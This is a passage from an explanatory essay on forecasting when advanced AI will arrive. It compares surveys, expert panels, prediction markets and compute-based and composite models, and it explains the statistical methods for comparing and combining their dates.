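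They suggest several possible reasons. Respondents in the second group first had to estimate when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated and name an occupation likely to be among the last automated, which may have made the obstacles more vivid. These respondents also weren't told to assume that science continues undisturbed. Some may have thought about when companies would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to.

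Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make that last mistake in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which contradicts the survey's wording.

Survey dates also depend on whether respondents are asked for years or probabilities. In 2023, respondents who named years for fixed probabilities put the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues weight the two groups equally because they don't know which is more accurate. Their combined date is 2047, but the first group alone would have given about 2040 and the second about 2057.

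A large sample doesn't help with any of this. It gives a more precise estimate of the average researcher's answer, but the average researcher is an expert in AI and not necessarily in forecasting. According to Portfolio, only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited for the latest round replied, and the sample probably has too few researchers from frontier AI companies, which publish less and less in the venues the survey draws on. The answers were also 21 months old when they appeared, so respondents hadn't seen any of the 2025 and 2026 models on which the January forecast and its tests depend.

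### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the institute's results from April and May 2026.

The institute counts a system as artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if it is commercially available and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same article gives a looser definition, under which the system has to beat the best humans at the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks.

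The median expert gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also give 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The year 2050 is therefore a conditional median. To get the chance of AGI by a given year, a reader has to multiply by 0.8:

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
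|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

If the overall chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057. Quoting 2050 as the date by which experts give AGI a 50% chance therefore puts their forecast about seven years too early. This estimate is approximate because it multiplies the panel's medians, and the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

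The panel also forecasts its own future opinion. If most panelists recognise AGI only years after it exists, a correct forecast of when they will agree that it exists gives too late a date for AGI itself. Such forecasts are easy to misread. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, the institute corrected its report on an earlier question to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to judge that the world in 2030 most resembles a scenario of rapid progress. This differs from giving rapid progress a 23% chance, because an expert could be sure that exactly 23% of panelists will choose the scenario and equally sure that they will be wrong.

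The institute also asked when a model would have an 80% time horizon of eight hours on METR's scale, so the answers can be compared directly with the January forecast. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original suite, which is 4.2 doublings short of eight hours. At the January pace of 131 days per doubling, a model would reach eight hours in late May 2027.

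The experts also predicted that the 80% horizon would rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes only another 1.2 doublings, but the median expert allows at least three years for them, or nearly two and a half years per doubling. Some experts may expect progress to slow that sharply, but it seems more likely that many answered the two questions without checking that their answers were consistent. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes.

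### Prediction platforms

Prediction platforms collect forecasts continuously. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens by a certain date. If a contract that pays $1 costs 40 cents, traders put the chance of the event at about 40%. Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines probabilities from its users and scores each user's forecasts once the outcome is known.

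Sarma and colleagues report that central estimates on prediction markets are now in the 2030s. They also report that estimates on Metaculus, whose questions set specific capability tests for "weak" and "strong" AGI, have fallen from 50 years away to five years from 2025. Language models drafted most of their review's text, which human researchers directed and checked, so the review is a better guide to the overall trend than to exact figures.

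Forecasters on a prediction platform can update within hours of a new model's release, whereas the AI Impacts survey took 21 months to appear. But they are predicting when a question's exact criteria will be met, and a system can meet a list of tests without being able to do most jobs. They have also had little feedback so far, because hardly any long-range questions about AGI have been settled. On a market, traders who think a distant date is wrong have to tie up their money for years to profit, which weakens their incentive to correct the price.

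### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model forecasts when transformative AI will arrive by estimating when someone could afford to train it. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Cotra first estimates the training compute required, using the brain as a guide. She estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second. Over a billion seconds, or 32 years, that comes to 10²⁴ operations, which is one possible requirement. Another is the roughly 10⁴¹ operations that nervous systems performed over the whole of evolution. For requirements between these two, she estimates how much data artificial neural networks of roughly the brain's size would need. She then weights these anchors to get a probability distribution for the compute required with 2020 algorithms.

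Three trends then bring the requirement within reach. Better algorithms reduce it by half every two to three years. A dollar buys twice as many operations about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run doubles about every two years, until it reaches around 1% of the output of the largest national economy. For each year, Cotra compares what a developer can afford with what the system requires:

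affordable operations = spending × operations per dollar

P(affordable by year t) = P(operations required in year t ≤ affordable operations in year t)

The probability for a single year is the increase from the year before. Her median came out at around 2050.

All three trends are exponential, so the model makes the same kind of extrapolation as the January forecast. But its milestone is a distribution spanning 17 powers of ten instead of a fixed number.

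Effective compute has since grown much faster than Cotra assumed. Her trends multiply it by about 2.5 a year, while the long-run rates that Whitfill and colleagues estimate multiply it by about 16 a year. The next table shows how the faster growth changes the dates. The probabilities are invented for illustration, and the table assumes that the largest affordable training run at the start of 2025 is 10²⁶ operations.

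| Operations required | Chance that this is enough | Date at 2.5-fold a year | Date at 16-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 10% | 2030 | 2026 |
| 10³¹ | 30% | 2037 | 2029 |
| 10³⁴ | 50% | 2045 | 2031 |
| 10³⁷ | 70% | 2052 | 2034 |
| 10⁴¹ | 90% | 2062 | 2037 |

The median moves 14 years earlier without any new knowledge about the brain. The range from 10% to 90% also shrinks, from 32 years to 11, because fast growth crosses many powers of ten in a short time. A model of this kind can therefore look increasingly certain even though its forecaster knows no more about how much compute is required. The dates in the last column are too early if growth slows before the 2030s, as Whitfill and colleagues expect. The later dates in the column before it are also too early, because they ignore the limit on spending.

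The weakest part of these compute-based models is using biology to estimate how much compute training will take. Evolution and childhood are the only known processes that have produced general intelligence, so they are a natural basis for an order-of-magnitude estimate. But an AI company might need far less compute than evolution used, and training with as many operations as a brain performs during childhood doesn't guarantee general intelligence.

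### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, replaces the anchors with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to how a model's errors fall as its training compute grows. A language model predicts text one piece at a time, and its loss measures how much the actual text surprises it. Even a perfect model of human writing would have some loss, because people are not fully predictable. The excess above that minimum determines how easily an ideal judge could tell the model's text from a human's:

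words needed to tell them apart = ln(odds the judge wants) / excess loss per word

Suppose the judge wants odds of nine to one, which have a natural logarithm of 2.2. If the excess loss is 0.01 per word, the judge needs about 220 words. If it is 0.0001, the judge needs 22,000, which is longer than most scientific papers. The forecaster extends the scaling law until the excess is that small and finds the compute required. The argument is that if nobody can distinguish the model's papers from those of scientists, the model can do the scientists' work. Other training methods may need less compute than training the model to imitate people, so the result is closer to an upper limit on the compute required than to a best guess.

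The rest of the method resembles Cotra's. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that Epoch AI's default inputs give a median of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70% chance of it by 2050. The defaults extrapolate historical trends and don't represent the overall beliefs of Epoch AI's staff.

The Direct Approach avoids guessing about brains, but it extends a scaling law far beyond the data behind it. Companies now also train models with reinforcement learning, so imitation of human text explains less of what the models can do. The AI Futures Model, described next, calls the idea that one figure for training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught". This is a problem for biological anchors as much as for the Direct Approach.

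### The AI Futures Model

Composite models add the effect of AI on AI research. The best known is the AI Futures Model, from the group that published *AI 2027*. It forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive, which it defines as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The model forecasts effective compute from trends in chips and staff, plus the help researchers get from AI. The forecaster also has to say how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. At first the group based this number on METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, list two serious weaknesses of that method. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder has, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagree about how superexponential the trend is. According to an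 earlier note for METR, changing only the factor by which each doubling gets easier can move the date from 2028 to 2050.

They now prefer to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Without any help from AI, the uplift is 1, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Their simple version has three inputs and is an ordinary exponential forecast:

date = start + doubling time × log2((uplift required − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

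Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the three, puts today's uplift at 2, its doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The ratio is 19, or 4.2 doublings, which take 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, when the update came out, gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows how much depends on each of them:

| Change | Date |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4, as in a survey of Anthropic's staff | late September 2027 |
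| Uplift today is 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | late April 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.6 months | late November 2027 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | early September 2028 |

The main advantage of this method over time horizons is that the definition of the milestone matters little. Today's uplift matters more, and it is hard to measure. The low figure comes from a METR trial that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The high figure comes from employees' own estimates. Kokotajlo thinks these are probably inflated, but if they are inflated by a constant factor, the doubling time is still right.

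Another method extrapolates the annual revenue of the leading AI company. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* treats this revenue as an exponential function of the Epoch index, because it has grown tenfold for every 15 points. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much compute a company sets aside for customers. Forecasters also have to guess how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in.

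In the full model, uplift grows almost exponentially at first, then faster as the Automated Coder gets close. This is because the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows a logistic curve that passes 100%, since the forecasters believe AI will eventually be able to do all of them. Each forecaster chooses how to weight the model's results for uplift, revenue and time horizons, then adjusts the output by hand. For example, Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60% because the model's forecast seemed overconfident.

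The model's characteristic weakness is that it relies so much on judgement. The forecasters tried to choose their inputs without looking at the resulting dates, but they admit they may have leaned towards the answers they already believed. Eli Lifland had also seen the results of the simple version before he set his uplift figures. All their dates assume that nobody slows AI down on purpose.

The published dates have moved quickly. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update shortened the group's timelines slightly. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a different milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, will probably arrive in 2027. This is an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best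 human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so his median became at least a year earlier in under three months.

METR's assessment of Anthropic caused the change. If METR's central estimates of the speed-up and AI's share in it are right, AI's contribution is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But the forecast could easily move back, because it moved this far on one uncertain assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

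### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa, reduces them to eight. Kwa spent about 15 hours on it and deliberately left out time horizons, superexponential growth and the possibility that AI ever automates research completely. Two equations do most of the work:

growth of S per year = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

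f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which f reaches one half, and v sets how quickly automation increases as models improve. The exponents α and ζ describe the returns to labour and compute, while β sets how much harder further improvements are to find as software gets better.

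Researchers work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks, they can put 1/(1 − f) times as much effort into each of the others. This uplift is 2 when AI does half the tasks and 100 when it does 99% of them. More automation means more research, which improves the software and allows still more automation.

Kwa draws the parameters from ranges that he calls educated guesses. He puts f between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, with software efficiency growing fivefold a year. Until 2029, compute grows 2.6-fold a year and the number of researchers doubles every year. Both then grow more slowly. The median date for 99% automation is late 2032 in the note's introduction and mid-2032 in its findings. The date depends mainly on v and β, and falls after 2036 only if both are unfavourable. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036,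 unless progress stalls or someone slows it down.

That is a strong claim for a model nobody can backtest. AI did hardly any AI research before 2025, as Kwa points out, so past data contain almost none of the feedback that drives the result. Agreement with the AI Futures Model is also a weak check, because Kwa built his model from it. METR calls Kwa's model a simplified version of the AI Futures Model in its *Progress Report* (2026).

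The second equation also implies an exponential forecast. Uplift minus 1 equals f/(1 − f), and it grows exponentially when effective compute does, as in Kokotajlo's three-input formula. If software efficiency grows fivefold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 13-fold. With v and f in the middle of Kwa's ranges, uplift minus 1 then doubles every nine months and the 99% mark arrives in September 2031. Kwa's median is about a year later, partly because compute growth slows after 2029 and partly because software efficiency grows more slowly than an exponential in his simulations.

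Suppose the uplift for all AI research was 2 in August 2026. It would reach 100 in September 2031 if uplift minus 1 doubles every nine months, and in May 2029 if it doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo assumes for coding. Uplift may well grow faster for coding than for the rest of research, so nine months could be right for all AI research and five months for coding.

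## Comparing and combining forecasts from different methods

Two forecast dates for advanced AI can be compared directly only if they match in five respects: the event, the conditions, the statistic, the date of the data and the form of uncertainty. People often read dates such as early September 2027, mid-2028, 2033 and 2042 as rival answers to one question. The table lists all five respects for the January forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo's Automated Coder forecast of April 2026, the latest AI Impacts survey and the forecasting website Metaculus, whose figure comes from Sarma and colleagues.

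| | Software trend | Composite model | Survey | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 50% success on 167-hour software tasks | AI coding help that a company values more than its human engineers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | A system meets the platform's tests for general AI |
| Conditions | Growth keeps its pace | Nobody slows AI down on purpose | Science continues without major disruption | None stated, so pauses and regulation count |
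| Statistic | Date when a line crosses a level | One forecaster's median | Year when the average probability reaches 50% | Median of the combined forecast |
| Date of the data | January 2026 | April 2026 | December 2024 | Early 2026 |
| Uncertainty | None in the formula | Distribution, adjusted by hand | Average of curves fitted to individual answers | Distribution combined from many users |
| Forecast date | Early September 2027 | Mid-2028 | 2042 | About 2033 |

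Some of these mismatches are easy to correct. Kokotajlo gives the Automated Coder a 50% chance of arriving by mid-2028 if nobody slows AI down. If a reader thinks a deliberate slowdown has a 30% chance of happening and would reduce the chance of arrival by then to 10%, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38, and the median moves past mid-2028. Metaculus users have presumably already accounted for a possible slowdown, because they predict what will actually happen.

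Forecasters who agree completely can still publish different dates if they report different statistics. For example, they might all expect a waiting time with a median of ten years, whose natural logarithm follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8. The mode, or most probable date, is then 5.3 years away and the mean is 13.8 years away, so their published dates could differ by more than eight years.

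Forecasts can also appear to disagree because some use older data. According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus median for AGI was about 2070 in 2020. It had fallen to 2039 by October 2022, when Epoch AI recorded it, and to about 2033 by early 2026. The people who answered the survey in December 2024 might give earlier dates today.

Whether two forecasts conflict also depends on the width of their ranges. Two dates five years apart conflict if each has a range of one year, but hardly at all if each has a range of 20 years. The January formula gives no range, so nobody can make this comparison until the forecaster adds one.

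### Definition or disagreement

A company could have a model that completes half of all month-long software tasks and still need its engineers for the other half. The gap between September 2027 and mid-2028 is therefore not evidence that the two forecasters disagree. Requiring 80% success on month-long tasks is enough to move the January date to between July and November 2028, later than Kokotajlo's median.

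The 15-year gap between the trend date and the survey date doesn't show a disagreement either, because the two forecasts are for different milestones. Machines that do every task better than people can also do month-long software tasks, so the survey's milestone can't come first. The forecasts would contradict each other only if the survey date were earlier.

The nine-year gap between the Metaculus and survey forecasts is harder to explain. According to Sarma and colleagues, the tests on Metaculus set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI, which makes its dates earlier. But Metaculus users are also different people from the survey respondents and have newer information, and the published figures don't show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

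Forecasts have to give dates for the same event before we can tell whether they really disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about an eight-hour time horizon makes that comparison possible. The median expert's date is more than two and a half years later than the January pace implies, and a difference in definitions does not explain the gap.

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often mix up: a capability exists, then companies deploy it widely, then it measurably changes the economy or society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Productivity across whole sectors rose only two to four decades after American factories adopted electricity. AI might spread much faster because companies can distribute software over the internet.

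Even careful authors can define the same term inconsistently. Sarma and colleagues describe high-level machine intelligence in one chapter as systems that do most professions as well as a typical human, and elsewhere as machines that outperform people at every task. The first definition is much easier to meet, and only the second matches the survey they quote.

Differing definitions appear to explain some of the disagreement between AI forecasters, but not all of it. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. In a forecasting tournament on existential risks, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion.

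### Why agreement counts for less than it seems

Suppose two forecasters start with a 50% chance for some milestone, and each arrives at 70% after studying the evidence. If they studied unrelated evidence, a reader can multiply their odds (7/3 × 7/3 ≈ 5.4), which gives a probability of 84%. If both studied METR's chart, the second forecast adds no new evidence, so the probability stays at 70%.

Forecasts of AI share much of their evidence. Metaculus users and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel can all see METR's chart. METR's simpler model is derived from the AI Futures Model, which originally relied on time horizons. The newer method, based on coding uplift, relies less on the horizon trend, so its agreement with the January forecast is better evidence than the older version's agreement was.

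A comparison of forecasts can count the same forecast several times. An earlier comparison, *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023), covers five models and five forecasts based on judgement. One of the models is Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors. Cotra derived her own later judgement-based forecast from that model, and Holden Karnofsky drew on several of the models for his. If the biological anchors model is wrong, at least three of the ten forecasts are less reliable.

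Company spending doesn't independently confirm a forecast either. Sarma and colleagues note that the firms investing most in AI are often the ones predicting that it will arrive early, and that some may invest mainly because they fear falling behind a competitor. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Chip companies used Moore's law as a shared plan, and Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

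Sarma and colleagues call surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models independent, and say that the shift towards earlier dates in all of them strengthens the signal. They rate this shift as highly robust but give specific dates a low rating. In the same review, they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. That warning weakens the high rating, because forecasters who react to the same new models will move their dates in the same direction, whether or not the reaction is right.

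### Testing one forecast against another

Forecasters can settle some disputes by predicting the same outcomes and comparing their scores. Sarma and colleagues report that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran such a contest on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, and on a mathematics benchmark the result was far into the upper tail of their forecast distributions. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt's own forecasts were the best calibrated. Machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

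This is direct evidence about who forecasts benchmarks well, but weaker evidence about forecasts of AGI, which cover decades and depend on much more than test scores.

The difference between two forecasts' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. If both forecasts are updated after each result, and each new result favours the trend by three to one, five results together favour it by 3⁵ to one, or 243 to one. With equal priors, the trend then has a probability of 99.6%.

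That figure assumes that one of the two forecasts is true. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) warn in *Forecast combinations*, a review of more than 50 years of research, that this method ends up giving almost all the weight to one model as data accumulate, even if every model is wrong.

An encompassing test asks whether one forecast contains all the useful information in another. Let A and B be the forecasts and y the outcome. The test estimates λ in

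y − A = λ × (B − A) + error

The left side is A's error. If λ is 0, B does not help explain A's errors, so A encompasses B. If λ is 1, B encompasses A. A value in between means a mixture of the two would have done better than either.

METR's results since January allow a rough test of a 207-day doubling time (A) against an 89-day one (B). Measured in doublings, the results for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra give a λ of 0.62. The 95% interval, about −0.1 to 1.4, includes both 0 and 1, so the test can't rule out that either forecast encompasses the other. The inputs are also poor, since one is a lower bound and another is second-hand.

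Four good measurements would not have helped much, because both forecasts are exponential curves with the same starting point. Mixing them with a λ of 0.62 gives a third exponential curve, with a doubling time of 113 days. The test is more useful when the forecasts have different inputs, such as calendar time and training compute. But as long as compute grows steadily, B − A stays close to zero and λ is almost impossible to estimate.

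Losing an encompassing test isn't a good enough reason to discard a forecast. Wang and colleagues cite work by David Hendry and Michael Clements showing that after a sudden shift, a forecast that had added nothing to another can become the more accurate of the two, while the previously better one fails badly. A compute-based forecast might add nothing to the January trend for years, then become useful when companies can no longer buy chips at the old pace.

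### Averaging probabilities or log odds

Suppose someone who trusts the trend gives the January milestone a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and someone who expects compute to slow gives it 20%. The simplest way to combine them is to average the probabilities:

(0.70 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.45

The other common rule averages the logarithms of the odds. A probability of 70% means odds of 0.70/0.30 = 2.33, and 20% means odds of 0.25. Averaging the logarithms is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the square root:

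√(2.33 × 0.25) = 0.764

0.764 / 1.764 = 0.433

The result is about 43%, so the choice of rule hardly matters here. It matters much more when one of the probabilities is tiny:

| Forecasts | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 20% | 45% | 43% |
| 10% and 1% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 50% and one in a million | 25% | 0.1% |

The middle pair comes from the essay *Average probabilities, not log odds*. Averaging probabilities is clearly right if exactly one of two models is correct and nobody knows which. If the two are equally likely to be correct and one gives 50%, the overall probability is at least 25%, however small the other model's figure is.

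The advantage of averaging log odds is that forecasters get the same answer whether they combine their views before or after updating on the same evidence. Suppose both forecasters learn of a result that is three times as likely if the milestone will arrive in time as if it won't. Their odds triple, so their probabilities rise from 70% to 87.5% and from 20% to 43%. Averaging the new probabilities gives 65%, but averaging the old ones and then updating gives 71%. Averaging log odds gives 70% in either order.

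Wynroe and colleagues averaged probabilities for the five models, because each model starts from different assumptions and its weight can represent the chance that those assumptions are right. They averaged log odds for the five judgements, because each of those forecasters had already considered the available evidence. This division is sensible, although the reason for averaging probabilities doesn't fully apply to models that share assumptions.

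### Weighting by past accuracy

Equal weights don't account for one forecaster being better than the other. Bates and Granger, whose 1969 paper popularized combining forecasts, suggested weighting forecasters in inverse proportion to their past squared errors. If the trend forecaster's average squared error has been a quarter of the other's, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined probability is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.60.

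In practice, equal weights are hard to beat. Researchers call this the forecast combination puzzle, because well-chosen weights should do better in theory. Wang and colleagues say the usual explanation is that forecasters have to estimate the weights from limited data, and the errors in those estimates reduce accuracy more than better weights improve it. They recommend simple averages when there is little past data or when the process being forecast may change, and both are true of AI.

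Sarma and colleagues stress that nobody can score forecasters on their AGI predictions, because AGI hasn't happened. They cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI in which the experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. They propose forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, but say that how to turn the results into weights for long-range forecasts is unsolved.

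Wynroe and colleagues asked eight Epoch AI employees how far they trusted each forecast and averaged the answers. The table shows the result for the five models of transformative AI:

| Model | What it is based on | Chance by 2050 | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Compute, with the brain and evolution as guides | 47% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | Past AI research as a series of failed trials | 11% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
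| Phase transitions | How often the economy has changed its mode of growth | 8% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights | The share of necessary discoveries already made | 8% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | When computers can simulate a scanned brain | 25% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| Weighted average | | 27% | 2089 | |

The combined probability depends heavily on whose weights are used. One employee put 83% of the weight on biological anchors, which gives about 41% by 2050. Another put only 14% on biological anchors and 43% on semi-informative priors, which gives about 16%. Wynroe and colleagues warn that the choice of combination rule matters even more than the weights, but it matters less for 2050, since averaging log odds with the same average weights would give about 24%.

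They also warn that the models forecast slightly different things. Whole brain emulation, for example, would be one route to transformative AI, but not the only one. The review combined the five judgements separately, and their median is 2045.

### When combining helps

Combined forecasts have a good record in other fields. In 1906, Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to its actual weight. In a forecasting competition with 1,001 data series, organised by Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon, a simple average of several methods' forecasts beat the individual methods. In a later competition with 100,000 series, a simple average came third on the yearly data. The top three methods overall were more elaborate and learned from all the series at once, and a handful of AI trends is too few for that.

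Wang and colleagues explain that averaging works best when the individual forecasts are good and their errors differ, so that some are too high and others too low. Averaging adds little accuracy when the forecasts use the same information and similar methods. Most AI forecasts do, so the competition results probably overstate how much averaging their dates would help.

Averaging forecasts that can't all be right also hides their disagreement. Suppose one forecaster expects a milestone in 2028 and another in 2042, each with a standard deviation of three years. The average date is 2035, but the average of their two distributions gives only about a 2% chance that the milestone arrives within a year of 2035, because each forecaster considers that period unlikely. Averaging their dates percentile by percentile is worse here because it produces a single narrow peak at 2035, with a standard deviation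 of three years.

The average of 2089 in Epoch AI's table has the same problem, since none of the five models has a median close to it. The models differ on whether compute trends or the long history of failure is the better guide to AI, and a reader can't see that difference from the average alone.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that decision-makers look at the theories behind AGI forecasts instead of averaging the dates as if they were independent data points. They describe three groups. Scaling maximalists expect more compute and modest improvements to produce AGI by the early 2030s. Paradigm shift advocates think AI needs new ideas first, and their dates range from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. Economic sceptics may accept early dates for the technology but don't expect it to transform the economy until the 2040s or later.

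This is good advice for planning, but someone who has to decide on one budget or one bet still needs a single probability. A forecaster can provide both by stating what the weights mean. In the example with 70% and 20%, the dispute is about whether compute keeps growing at its old pace:

P(milestone) = P(compute keeps pace) × 0.70 + P(compute slows) × 0.20

The 45% estimate uses equal weights, which assumes that compute has a 50% chance of keeping pace. If that chance is 80%, the estimate rises to 60%. Forecasters can update the weights using news about chip supply long before anyone measures a 167-hour horizon.
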